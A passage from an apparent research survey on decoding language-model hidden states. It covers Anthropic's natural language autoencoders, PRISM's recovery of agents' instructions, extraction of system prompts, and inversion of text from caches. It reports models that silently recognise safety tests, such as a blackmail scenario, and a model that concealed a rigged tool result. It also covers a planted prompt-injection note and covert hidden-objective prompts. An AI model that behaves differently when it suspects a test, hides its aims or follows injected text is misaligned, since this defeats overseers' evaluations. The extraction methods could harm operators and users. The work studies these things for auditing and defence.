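h is the hidden state, which the researchers first rescale to length 1, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output from z. The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of h and AR(z). The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step moves its output a little closer to h. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. For the open-weight models, it writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes those that led to a smaller error more likely.

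The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning h̄ gave an average error of 0.50, say, and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

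Neither formula requires z to make sense to a person, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle end up using a private code. To get readable text, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets and describe the features of each that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained both copies on these summaries, which alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Without this step, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose. To check the finished autoencoders for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

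### Faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on five such conversations. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions portrayed the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the message. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

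This pattern suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's original language from faint cues. The researchers then found training examples that matched this description. This is the best-supported finding in the audit because the confirming evidence did not come from the decoder. An auditor without access to the training data could have formed the same hypothesis but would have found it much harder to confirm.

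In another test, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more to its answer than a feature for the 92 in the tool's result.

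The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it rhymes with "rabbit", and the description taken at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed rabbit to mouse, habit to house and carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference Δ to the model's hidden state:

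h′ = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and produced endings such as "a ferocious mouse", though the steering worked only about half the time. The edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", so the researchers tried one that did not contain the desired output. They used a prompt in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more frequent, and a random vector had less effect.

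### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are only informative if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, and a model can detect a test without writing that it has. One of Anthropic's scenarios tests whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not suggest that it suspected a test. However, the verbaliser's description of Opus 4.6's hidden states referred to a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model.

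To measure how common this is, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and had a language model flag any that referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript if it had even one flag. Three of the rates below come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, and the rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, comes from the paper itself.

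| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Claude.ai conversations whose users had opted in | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never mentioned an evaluation. Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the 4 per cent is a rough indication of how often the measure raises a false alarm.

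These percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but not as measures of how strongly the model suspects a test. Sampling more tokens would raise them, and in the blackmail scenario the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. The researchers had no direct record of what the model believed, so they varied the conditions and checked whether the rate changed as expected. When they steered the hidden states towards or away from awareness of testing, the rate rose or fell accordingly. Since the verbaliser reads the same hidden states that steering alters, this shows that the measure responds to changes in those states, but not that the unaltered states contained a suspicion. In a better test, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real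 requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

A developer could also ask the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might reason its way to a suspicion it did not have during the original exchange, or might not report honestly. They concede that a probe could avoid both problems.

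### The auditing game without the training data

In the 2025 auditing game, the only human team without access to the training data failed to find the model's hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when it had the autoencoder but no training data, and in under 3 per cent without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools.

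The researchers trained the autoencoder on generic text, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, which had already been trained on the documents about reward models' mistakes. When a description mentions "known reward model biases", the phrase may therefore come from the verbaliser's weights instead of the hidden state. This hardly matters for finding the aim, because that information came from the suspect model, but it would matter if an auditor wanted to show that the aim was active while the model wrote a particular reply.

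The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model mistakes. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to guide that choice. When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the documents, it usually found them almost at once, and the autoencoder brought no benefit.

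### Why a good reconstruction can be a false description

The descriptions contain confabulations, which are specific, plausible but false claims. In the couplet example, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

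Researchers can catch these errors because they have the text the model was reading. Claims about a model's intentions are harder to check, so the researchers sought outside evidence such as training data. Someone trying to extract secrets with only the hidden states can't check either kind of claim against the text, but could still look for claims that repeat.

Training does little to remove these errors because it rewards reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a hidden state and still describe it wrongly. For example, a verbaliser might name the same king whenever it received a hidden state from a text about his dynasty. The reconstructor could learn what the name stands for and return an accurate hidden state, even if none of the texts mentioned the king. Results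 from a similar decoder, which Chalnev developed independently, give some support to this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the decoder's descriptions picked out the correct hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same hidden states.

Copying the input can also produce a good score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built several autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it explained 64 per cent of the variance. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude because the models differ, but it makes a score in this range weak evidence that the descriptions contain anything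 beyond the input. When the autoencoders were trained for longer, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem or when an author had written a book.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the verbaliser's false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy without much loss elsewhere. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mostly by becoming vague. The short final stage would help someone extracting secrets at least as much as an auditor, since the extractor has fewer ways to spot a confabulation.

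Running an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to read. Anyone searching a large store of hidden states for something valuable would have to do the same.

### The Jacobian lens

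Anthropic published a second decoder in July 2026, which needs no additional language model. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that a hidden state disposes the model to write, either immediately or later. It refines the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer hidden state as if it were already in the form that the last layer uses. The new method first estimates how the remaining layers would transform it:

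J = average of ∂h_final/∂h
p = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final/∂h lists how much each number in the final hidden state changes when a number in the middle-layer hidden state changes slightly. The researchers average this matrix over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens to get J. Multiplying h by J approximates the effect of the remaining layers in a typical context. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the model's usual table of token vectors.

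During safety tests, the lists sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed the corresponding parts of the hidden states, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. This result is stronger evidence than the words alone because it shows that those parts affected the model's behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick".

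The lens reads mainly single tokens, and its output in roughly the first third of a model is mostly noise. But it is easy to reproduce. The website Neuronpedia hosts readings for open-weight models, and *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one such model.

### Inferring a user's traits

The description that led Anthropic to its faulty training data contained a guess about a user's first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions can also reveal other traits, including gender and occupation, when a model can infer them from context. Auditors can use the descriptions to see what a model assumes about people, but someone could also use them to profile a user.

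Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a decoder can recover traits of a writer that the model itself fails to report. They used blog posts by people in three age groups and English essays by people with nine different first languages, and removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They asked Qwen3-8B about the writer in 32 different wordings, once with the document and once with the decoder's descriptions of hidden states from several points in it. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions. Its hidden states evidently contained clues that it did not use when answering from the document itself.

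Claude Opus 4.8 identified the traits much more accurately from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B did with the decoder, so a host that wanted to profile its users would do better to give their messages to a stronger model. A profiler who has only the hidden states cannot do this, but the decoder may also reveal some of the text, since its descriptions sometimes quote it. The basic autoencoder for Qwen3-8B reproduced runs of 2.8 tokens on average, and a version that read 12 neighbouring hidden states reproduced runs of 11.2.

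An auditor may have reason to use the decoder even when the text is available. For instance, to find out whether a model gives worse advice to people it takes for foreigners, the auditor needs that model's guess about the user, right or wrong. A stronger model reading the same message would give a different guess. The profiler, however, wants the true answer, and the target model's guess may be wrong. In the language-switching case, Opus 4.6 based its guess about the user on spurious cues.

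### What a recipient can do with the released decoders

Anthropic's release covers four models, and each decoder reads one layer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the decoders still work after fine-tuning. For each model, it compares the fraction of variance explained on the original with that on 20 fine-tuned versions, each trained to conceal a different word.

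| Model | Layer | Change, ordinary prompts | Change, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The decoders for the three smaller models lost little or nothing. The Llama decoder became much worse on the prompts that mattered most, although it had started from a higher level. Heavy retraining made the original decoder useless for Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

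Someone with both the original and the fine-tuned weights can also decode the difference between the two models' hidden states. With this method, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the concealed word for most of the fine-tuned models. The clearest readings came from tokens before the user's message, so the researchers did not need a clever question or any output from the fine-tuned model. However, the decoders often mentioned "book" whichever word a model was hiding, so not every mention revealed a concealed word.

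The activation-difference method of Minder, Dumas and colleagues, which is simpler and requires no trained decoder, did better than the autoencoder at identifying what three misaligned models had learned. On a scale from 1 to 5, an agent scored 3.55 with that method, 3.18 with an activation oracle, 2.67 with the autoencoder and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with a text's genre and format and mention its subject in passing, and the agent mistook the repeated genre and format labels for the main finding.

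People using the four released decoders cannot read a stranger's conversation with Claude, because none of the decoders fits a Claude model. They also cannot read a stranger's conversation with an open-weight model on a company's server, because they would not have the hidden states. They can investigate the open-weight model itself, including any lightly fine-tuned version whose weights its owner has published or lost control of. The evidence for extraction comes from laboratory experiments. Bazzani and Mossing used existing research collections of texts, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues used planted secrets, so neither group recovered anything that someone was trying to protect.

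### Whether to publish

Publishing interpretability research can help attackers evade a model's safeguards as well as read private data. Barez and colleagues give the example of a study that explains how a model refuses dangerous requests. Someone with access to the model could use the study to write requests that do not trigger the refusal. If it becomes public which SAE features a developer monitors, attackers can look for inputs that do not activate them. Capable models might also learn to encode information in forms that published tools do not read.

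In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure. They say researchers should weigh the potential harm of publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, withhold the analysis if the harm warrants it, and work with the developer to fix a deployed model's weaknesses before describing them publicly. But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research in general. They argue that openness lets other researchers check and repeat results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

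Work on Anthropic's decoders at the University of Southern Denmark supports that argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen the decoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model but had not studied this carefully. Because the decoders were public, the Danish researchers could show where transfer fails, which an auditor needs to know before trusting a reading of a fine-tuned model.

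Responsible disclosure delays publication so that a developer can fix a flaw in a particular model. It suits a general decoding method less well, because there is nothing to fix. The main protection is to keep hidden states away from people who are not entitled to the information in them, and companies need to do this whether or not a particular paper is published.

For open-weight models, withholding the method would probably have gained little time. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev developed his version at about the same time as Anthropic. The cost is also modest. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the preparatory training or failed attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues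 call the process potentially prohibitive for the largest models, but a small company could afford it for a mid-sized one. Withholding the finished decoders would mainly have stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to train their own.

Withholding a trained decoder makes more sense for a closed model. A thief who obtained stored hidden states from Claude, but not its weights, could not train an autoencoder the way Anthropic did, because both halves begin as copies of the target model. Zhao and colleagues' cross-model decoder does not need the target's weights, but training it still required the target's hidden states for many known texts. A finished decoder for Claude would spare the thief that work, so Anthropic has a good reason to guard its own decoders even though it has published the method.

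## Recovering an agent's instructions from its hidden states

An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a customer database. It reads whatever the tools return, including text that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a document or web page, hoping that the agent will treat it as part of its task. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meeting transcript containing a "processing note" that tells the assistant to present HubSpot, a brand of sales software, as objectively superior. A manager who reads the agent's summary can't tell whether the praise for HubSpot came from the people at the meeting or from the note. An auditor would want a list of the instructions the agent was following when it wrote the summary. Because attention passes information on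 to later tokens, the hidden states of the summary may contain information about the note.

### Asking questions about hidden states

Patchscopes reads hidden states without training a model for the task. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer questions about hidden states, and they say they were the first to do so. Activation oracles later extended the approach. Each of the 16,732 training examples in *LatentQA* combines an instruction and a user's message with questions about how the model will behave. In one, the model is instructed to be a pirate and the user asks what colour the sky is. When asked what the model's goal is, the decoder should answer that it is to sail the seven seas.

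The researchers ran the instruction and the message through Llama 3 8B, recorded the hidden states at layer 15, and trained a copy of Llama, the decoder, to answer the question from them. The decoder could have learned to rely on the hidden states of the instruction's own tokens, which still contain much of its wording. For part of the training, the researchers therefore supplied only the hidden states of the tokens after the instruction. Attention had carried some information about the instruction into these states, and the decoder had to learn to use it.

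They then tested whether the decoder could recover a system prompt that told Llama to pretend to be a particular person. The decoder received only the hidden states from the user's message. For a list of 25 scientists, the researchers asked it for the assistant's most famous discovery and had GPT-4 choose the most likely scientist from its answers. This did 18.7 percentage points better than having GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including Llama's reply. In one conversation, Llama played Claude Shannon and wrote about a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing just as well, but the decoder answered with information theory. On an easier list that mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters, the advantage was only 2.7 points.

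A one-line persona is much simpler than a company's system prompt. An auditor who does not suspect a planted instruction may also never ask about it.

### PRISM: a list instead of an answer

Gressel and colleagues trained PRISM to turn a target model's hidden states into a bulleted list of the instructions in its prompt, including prohibitions and minor constraints, without needing a question. Their main target is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. PRISM receives its layer 16 hidden states for the last 128 tokens of its reply, but not the text of the prompt or the reply. PRISM's decoder reuses the target's weights and adds a small set of trained ones, so a host could run it without loading a second full model.

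Two measures describe the quality of a list, and a third combines them:

coverage = true instructions recovered / all true instructions
hallucination = unsupported items reported / all items reported
reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

The scoring penalizes missed instructions more than invented ones because an auditor can check an invented item but won't notice a missed one. There is no length penalty if the number of listed items is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the number of true instructions. Outside that range, the penalty is 0.15 for each item too many or too few.

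Suppose a user gives a model four instructions: write an email to my boss, keep it polite, mention the date of the meeting, and don't reveal that the meeting is a surprise party. Suppose also that a reading of the model's hidden states lists five items: an email to the boss, a polite tone, the date of a meeting, a professional style and an attached agenda. The first three match true instructions, the fourth is a fair inference from the email, and the fifth has no basis. Coverage is 3/4 = 0.75 and hallucination is 1/5 = 0.2. The list is within the limits of two and six items, so there is no length penalty, and the reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.67. The list gets this score even though it omits the instruction about the surprise party, which an auditor or a thief would most want to know. Gressel and colleagues therefore also report how many of the planted or covert instructions each method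 recovers.

PRISM's training had two stages. In the first, it learned from about 280,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce a reference list of instructions word for word. This training penalises a correct item that is worded differently, and does not distinguish between leaving out an instruction and inventing one. In the second stage, PRISM wrote six lists for each example, another language model judged them, and training made the lists with higher rewards more likely. Neither stage included prompt injections or hidden aims.

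The 1,000 test prompts fall into four equal groups. The first contains simple, harmless tasks, and the second contains harmless prompts with several rules about role, style and format. In the third, a document, email or web page contains an injected instruction. In the fourth, the system prompt gives the assistant a covert aim, such as steering users towards a product, and tells it to conceal this. The researchers wrote the prompts in the last two groups themselves and kept those where Qwen followed the planted instruction. They compared PRISM with other decoders and with GPT-5.5, which read the text of Qwen's reply but not the prompt.

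| Share of instructions recovered | PRISM | Activation oracle for the same model | GPT-5.5 reading the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 97.7% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Rules about role, style and format | 76.1% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Prompt injection | 68.5% | 42.9% | 53.6% |
| Hidden objectives | 64.6% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| Average of the four groups | 76.7% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| Planted and covert instructions only | 76.0% | 44.8% | 54.6% |

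PRISM's average reward was 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the activation oracle, the best alternative. PRISM reached 0.653 after only the first stage of training. Much of its lead therefore comes from training on this particular task, which the oracle was not trained to do.

GPT-5.5's reward of only 0.361 understates its performance. It recovered more instructions than the oracle and invented none, so the difference between its coverage and its reward must come from the length penalty. Coverage is the fairer comparison, and by that measure PRISM leads a reader of the reply by 18 percentage points, or by 21 for the planted and covert instructions.

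PRISM also worked on prompts that the researchers had not written. On 24,953 examples from three public collections of prompt injections, it recovered 77.2 per cent of instructions overall, but only 66.7 per cent in the collection that involves agents using tools. Versions of PRISM for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 3 8B, recovered 70.9 and 61.7 per cent on the original tests.

Only 2 per cent of PRISM's items counted as hallucinations in the main tests, but the judge was lenient. It was told to accept an item if the prompt or reply contained a constraint of the same kind, even if the item had the wrong number or name. If an item correctly reported a covert promotion but named the wrong brand, the error would lower the coverage score but not count as a hallucination. An auditor should check such details before accusing anyone, and someone stealing a prompt would have to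 check them before relying on it.

### Instructions received and instructions followed

An auditor who has the agent's full prompt can get the instructions more easily from it than from hidden states. Gressel and colleagues produced their reference lists by having Qwen extract the instructions from each prompt. People checked 180 of these items and found 176 fully correct. None of the methods compared had access to the prompt, so the results do not show that PRISM would help someone who could search the prompt for a planted instruction.

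A decoder would be more useful if it could identify the instructions that are steering the agent, but the reference lists record only what the model was told. PRISM can also list instructions that the model refused. Qwen complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts designed to get around safety training, yet PRISM recovered 61.5 per cent of the adversarial instructions in them. So if PRISM lists an injected instruction, the auditor still has to find out whether the agent obeyed it. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose new reference lists that mark each instruction as followed, refused or ignored.

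Some of what PRISM recovers comes from the reply itself. To measure this, the researchers kept Qwen's reply fixed and recorded its hidden states again while preventing the reply's tokens from attending to the prompt. Average coverage fell from 76.7 to 53.8 per cent, slightly below what GPT-5.5 achieved from the text. On simple tasks it stayed at 93 per cent, because a reply usually makes a simple request obvious. On hidden objectives it fell from 64.6 to 32.8 per cent. PRISM was not trained on hidden states produced this way, so the fall may overstate how much the prompt contributes. Still, the results suggest that hidden states are most useful when the reply reveals little about the instructions.

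### When the list is a company's secret

Someone extracting a company's system prompt, such as a competitor, wants every instruction in it, whether or not the model obeyed it. The hidden-objective tests resemble this kind of theft because each has a system prompt that the assistant must not reveal. In these tests, PRISM recovered 84.4 per cent of the instructions that encoded the covert aim or its concealment. The computation would be the same if the prompt contained a firm's pricing rules instead.

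The host already has the system prompt, as it does users' text, and so does the operator who wrote the prompt. A decoder therefore helps only someone who obtains hidden states without the prompt, such as from monitoring records or data sent to an outside contractor. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, a 2026 paper, recovers the general meaning of a prompt from a single hidden state obtained without access to the text.

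A monitoring system like PRISM could create the records needed to recover an agent's instructions. Each reading uses 128 hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which take up roughly a megabyte at two bytes per number. A company could easily keep millions of these readings and treat them as harmless technical data. Gressel and colleagues advise companies to treat hidden states as sensitive, restrict access to them, keep them for as short a time as possible and tell the people affected. An operator could also decode the hidden states immediately and discard them, although the resulting list would need the same protection as the prompt.

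Someone who stole such records would also need a decoder for the right model. If the product were built on an open-weight model, the thief could afford to train one, since training PRISM took about 65 hours on a single graphics card and the code and training data are public. For a closed model, the thief would have no weights from which to build the decoder, as already described for Claude. Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM only on synthetic and public prompts, and report no case of anyone using it to take a real company's instructions.

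### Recovering prompts from replies alone

Anyone who can use a service can try to work out its system prompt from its replies, without access to hidden states. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a small model called output2prompt to do this. It takes 64 short replies to ordinary questions and writes the system prompt most likely to have led to them. The questions look like any other customer's, so filters that block suspicious requests do not help. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

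When the method reconstructed synthetic system prompts similar to those in its training data, GPT-4o nearly always judged that the reconstruction would produce outputs similar to the original's. For 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, GPT-4o judged the same 65.5 per cent of the time. The reconstructions shared little exact wording with the real prompts, but someone doesn't need the exact wording to copy an app. The method also worked on replies from models other than the one used in training, including GPT-4.

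Output2prompt can recover only what affects the replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes the assistant a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and a technologist after that. Someone who does not know the keyword would recover only the historian role. The method also shortens long prompts, producing reconstructions that averaged 204 tokens from originals that averaged 433.

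Later work has looked for more information in the same replies or used more of what a service returns. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from scratch to predict text backwards, using examples that the target model generated. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses the probabilities of possible next tokens, which requires an interface that reveals them. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports obtaining system prompts from 41 commercial models through ordinary chat access. For most of them, the only check was whether repeated answers agreed, and a model that generated the same plausible but false prompt each time would also pass.

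The number of replies an extractor sees affects how much it can recover. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an extractor who sees a single reply to another person's prompt from a user of a web service, who can collect many replies governed by the same system prompt. Gressel and colleagues' comparison gave GPT-5.5 only one reply, so it probably understates what a user could recover from many replies without hidden states.

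Agents are harder targets for these methods. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method on prompts ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial system prompts of more than 4,000. The method did worse as prompts grew longer and more structured, and worse again when the service showed only its final answer, without its reasoning or tool use. Their own method did better, but they also show that some common similarity scores are unreliable. One original instruction told an agent to open a calendar. A version that told it to refuse access scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the original, while a correct paraphrase in a different format scored 27.

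Hidden states could therefore help an extractor most when the target is an agent with a long system prompt whose visible outputs are mostly actions. But PRISM's test prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long, and Gressel and colleagues expect it to perform worse when instructions are spread over longer tasks. They also did not compare it with output2prompt on the same prompts.

For companies, leaks through replies are the more immediate concern. Li, Lin and colleagues took some of their test prompts from public collections of leaked system prompts, so system prompts already leak outside the laboratory, by whatever method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators should not treat prompts as secrets or rely on them to prevent copying. In a blog post about their paper, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) compares a system prompt to the code of a web page, which visitors can read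 if they try hard enough. An operator who keeps passwords and confidential business rules out of the system prompt loses much less if somebody decodes it. This precaution does not protect the emails and documents that an agent reads for its users, because the agent needs their contents to do its work.

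## Recovering users' text from hidden states and caches

Whoever hosts a language model normally has its users' text. But some systems send hidden states to a machine that is not supposed to see the text, and others store hidden states, or vectors computed from them, with less protection than the text. In 2025, several groups showed that someone who has the model's weights and obtains these states or vectors for every token can often reconstruct the text word for word.

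### Why hidden states leave the machine that computed them

Large models do not fit on ordinary hardware, so some systems divide a model's layers between computers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a typical system in which the user's computer runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states, but not the text, to servers that run most of the rest. Dong, Meng and colleagues point out in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) that companies may also send hidden states to an outside firm for safety auditing, because the states help to detect factual errors and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

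Services also store some hidden information to avoid recomputing it. In each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every token. For each later token, the model uses the keys to calculate how much weight to give each value. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as a conversation goes on, so services keep them in a KV cache. The cache can grow to gigabytes, and services move it between machines and into shared storage. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that services normally encrypt their connection to the user but almost always leave the cache unencrypted, because encrypting so much data would slow replies too much.

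Some newer models replace part of this growing cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size table of numbers that changes with every token. A service can save the table when a conversation ends and load it for the next one. As Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, something a user wrote earlier can then influence later replies even though it no longer appears in the visible prompt.

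### Testing the text one token at a time

In nearly all current chat models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Someone who has the weights and a sequence of hidden states can therefore start with the first state, run the model on every possible first token and keep the token whose hidden state matches. With the first token known, the same test identifies the second, and so on to the end. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, the numbers of candidates are:

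whole texts: 128,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹¹
one token at a time: 128,000 × 100 = 12.8 million

A combination lock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 settings, but if each wheel clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 30 tries. Hidden states similarly let an attacker confirm each word separately. The 12.8 million guesses are also a maximum, because an attacker can test likely words first.

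To run the search, an attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden state of every token from the beginning of the text. If some states are missing, the attacker has to guess all the tokens in the gap together, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with the size of the gap.

### A proof that different texts give different states

The search would fail if many texts led to the same hidden state. One might expect this, because parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector, so two vectors that differ only in length can come out identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such losses almost never make two texts indistinguishable to the model as a whole. A model is injective if

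s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

where s and s′ are any two texts that fit into its context window and r(s) is the final hidden state of the last token in s. The theorem holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one over the random choice of the model's starting weights.

For two given texts, the researchers consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights θ:

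d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and other very smooth operations, so d is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (θ − 3)² is zero only at θ = 3, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly 3. One setting of the weights that separates the two texts is enough to show that d is not zero everywhere. The researchers construct one, in some cases by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the texts differ. Because only finitely many texts fit into the context window, the result extends to all pairs at once.

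Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of two texts colliding stays at zero after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, provided that the step sizes lie between 0 and 1. This is because a step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

The proof also assumes smooth activation functions and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Somebody could deliberately build a model that violates the conclusion, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to save memory, either. A larger limitation for an attacker is that the theorem guarantees no minimum distance between states, so two distinct states could differ by less than a computer's rounding errors.

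To address this gap, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none closer than their collision threshold of 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among some 343 billion pairs. Rounding the weights of several models to four bits did not produce collisions either.

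They also recovered text from the hidden states at one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model. Their search reconstructed all 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. With a four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, it reconstructed 10-token prompts perfectly in about nine minutes each, after testing roughly 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token. The method tolerates noise in the hidden states as long as the error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

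According to the theorem, the last token's hidden state alone identifies the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from that state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states more generally that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing it. Zhao and colleagues' cross-model decoder also works from a single hidden state, but its reconstructions contain mistakes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to a model's complete list of next-token probabilities.

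### Why shuffling the numbers failed

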